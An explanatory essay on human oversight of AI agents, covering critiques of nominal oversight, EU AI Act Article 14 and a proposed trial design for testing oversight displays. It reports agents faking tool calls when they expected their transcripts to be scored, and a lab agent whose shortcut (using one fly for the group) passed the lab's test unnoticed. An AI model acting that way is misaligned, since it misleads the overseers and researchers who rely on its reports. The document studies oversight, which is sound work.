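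In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July primer from Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) apply this argument to agents. They call oversight nominal when a pause button, approval prompt or progress report gives the appearance of supervision without the conditions users need to act. Users then risk becoming "liability sponges". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add that long use of automation can weaken the skills and attention that oversight requires. If they are right, a user who could supervise an agent in her first month might be less able to do so a year later, even with the same display.

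Green's argument about blame is stronger than his argument about legitimacy. He shows that officials used human review to justify flawed systems, but his examples can't show what they would have done without it. They might have rejected the systems or used them with no review. Requiring review makes things worse only in the first case, or if it weakens other safeguards. Green thinks much of his analysis applies outside government, but his evidence comes mainly from algorithms that give a single prediction.

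He also opposes letting governments run algorithms unsupervised. He proposes requiring an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it can use an algorithm.

### What defenders of oversight can reply

If nobody is responsible for checking an agent, a person it harms may not know whom to ask for an explanation. This is a reason to give the responsibility to people who can act on it. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or demand an independent review, and give those people time and training. A company can do this for its employees, but someone using an agent at home to cancel a puzzle app has no such support, so more of the responsibility should stay with the agent's maker.

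Records may also deter carelessness, because a company that makes an agent has a reason to prevent mistakes if it expects outsiders to examine the logs, even if its customers never look. This depends on whether anyone outside the company can get the logs and impose a penalty. Passi and Singh therefore want organizations to demand access to incident records before adopting an agent. Records are less certain to deter the agent itself, since some agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts responded by faking tool calls.

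Expert users can benefit from details that are useless to most people. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the average, so the final figures passed the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

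This is good evidence that a trace can help experts who have enough time, but it is one case from a team whose job was to evaluate agents, so it doesn't show that a trace helps a typical user. Passi and Singh suggest giving detailed traces to experts doing important work, and automatic alerts and simpler summaries to novices.

Finally, people may have a right to know what an agent did in their name, whether or not this helps them catch mistakes. Evidence that users catch few mistakes can't refute that claim, which is about what they are owed. The claim is a good reason to let users see the trace whenever they want, but it doesn't entitle the maker to advertise the trace as protection or to blame users for not reading it.

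### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
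- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law makes exceptions for some police and border work.

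*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the law covers matters such as accuracy, data quality, record keeping and cybersecurity in separate articles, and that Article 14, on human oversight, deals especially with the risks that remain. This partly answers Green's objection, because a maker can't lawfully use human review to excuse a system that fails the other requirements.

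The duty to make people aware of automation bias is the part of Article 14 most likely to be met only for show. Laux and Ruschemeier, who believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, warn that makers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system, so a notice is unlikely to reduce the bias much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice wouldn't satisfy Article 14 either, because the law requires oversight to be effective.

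Enforcing that reading would be difficult. A single bad decision is seldom enough to prove automation bias, and people may disagree about the right answer to some questions, such as whether a hiring process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a maker might also overcorrect by encouraging reviewers to reject more of the system's output so that they can't be accused of trusting it too much. Reviewers would then reject some correct output, harming the organization using the system and the people it makes decisions about.

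Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, so it doesn't cover most everyday uses of an agent. High-risk uses include AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Some AI systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, also count. An agent that cancels a newspaper subscription probably isn't high-risk, but one that a company uses to select job applicants could well be. The law also puts duties on organizations that use high-risk systems, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that it exempts people using AI for personal, non-professional activities.

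As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Makers update agents often, so agents may not stay exempt for long, depending on what counts as significant.

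The same regulation weakened a duty to train people. Organizations must now help their staff learn about AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of knowledge.

### A trial that could tell theater from oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight, and Green wants evidence of it before a system goes into use. A randomized trial could provide that evidence. The maker would give all participants the same agent, tasks and way to stop or reverse an action, but show the display to only a random half. At an unpredictable moment, the agent would appear to make a mistake, such as choosing to cancel the newspaper, while the software prevented any real cancellation.

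The main result would be the hit rate, the share of people who stop or reverse the planted mistake. Researchers would also count false alarms and, before revealing the mistake, ask everyone how sure they are that the agent did the right thing. This table shows how to read some possible results, all invented. Confidence is rated from 1 to 7.

| Result | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average confidence | Interpretation |
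|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 14% | 5% | 4.0 | The starting point |
| Display A | 25% | 5% | 4.0 | More effective oversight |
| Display B | 25% | 15% | 3.5 | More suspicion, without better judgment |
| Display C | 14% | 5% | 5.5 | Disclosure theater |
| Display D | 14% | 5% | 4.0 | A failed display |

Users catch as many mistakes with Display B as with Display A, but Display B makes them worse at telling mistakes from correct actions. Their sensitivity (d′) is about 0.6 without a display, 0.4 with Display B, and about 1.0 with Display A.

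Researchers should measure confidence among everyone who faced a mistake, not only those who missed it. A useful display would help some careful users catch the mistake, so those who still missed it could be less careful, on average, than those who missed it without the display.

The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth finding. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands, so that is a reasonable starting point. Suppose a display would be worthwhile if it raised the hit rate to 25%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such an effect if it is real, and accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. If each person faces one mistake, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is

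n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With these figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1875) / 0.0121 ≈ 200.

The trial needs about 200 people per group, or 400 in total. If a fifth might drop out, it should start with 250 per group. Detecting a rise from 14% to 20% would take about 610 people per group, while detecting a rise to 35% would take about 60.

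Planting several mistakes per person would reduce the number of participants needed, but they would start looking for mistakes, as the players of the command-approval game did. One mistake among dozens of ordinary actions is closer to daily use.

A trial that finds no difference could still have missed a small benefit. If both groups of 200 caught 14% of the mistakes, the 95% interval for the display's effect would run from about −7 to +7 percentage points. That would rule out the 11-point improvement the researchers were looking for, but not a 5-point one. They should decide beforehand on the largest gain they would consider too small to matter, and describe the display as theater only if the trial rules out anything larger.

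The researchers should then repeat the test after several weeks of ordinary use to check for habituation. Someone told about one planted mistake will probably look for another, so the researchers could randomly assign people to face a mistake in either the first week or the sixth, and reveal nothing until the end. Because this design compares four groups, they would need about 1,400 people in total to show that the benefit had disappeared, with the hit rate falling from 25% back to 14%.

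To measure blame, researchers could run a separate experiment in which they describe the same cancelled newspaper to outsiders, tell a random half that the user had pressed "Allow" on the vague prompt, and ask who should pay. If outsiders blamed the user more because of a click that hadn't helped anyone catch the mistake, the prompt would be theater even if it didn't affect her confidence.

These trials would miss benefits that reach everyone. For example, if a few users' complaints led to a fix, people without the display would get it too. To measure those benefits, researchers would have to compare whole products or versions over time. A large company could easily run the main trial, though. Anthropic's study had 1,053 testers, more than enough for two groups, but all of them saw the prompts.
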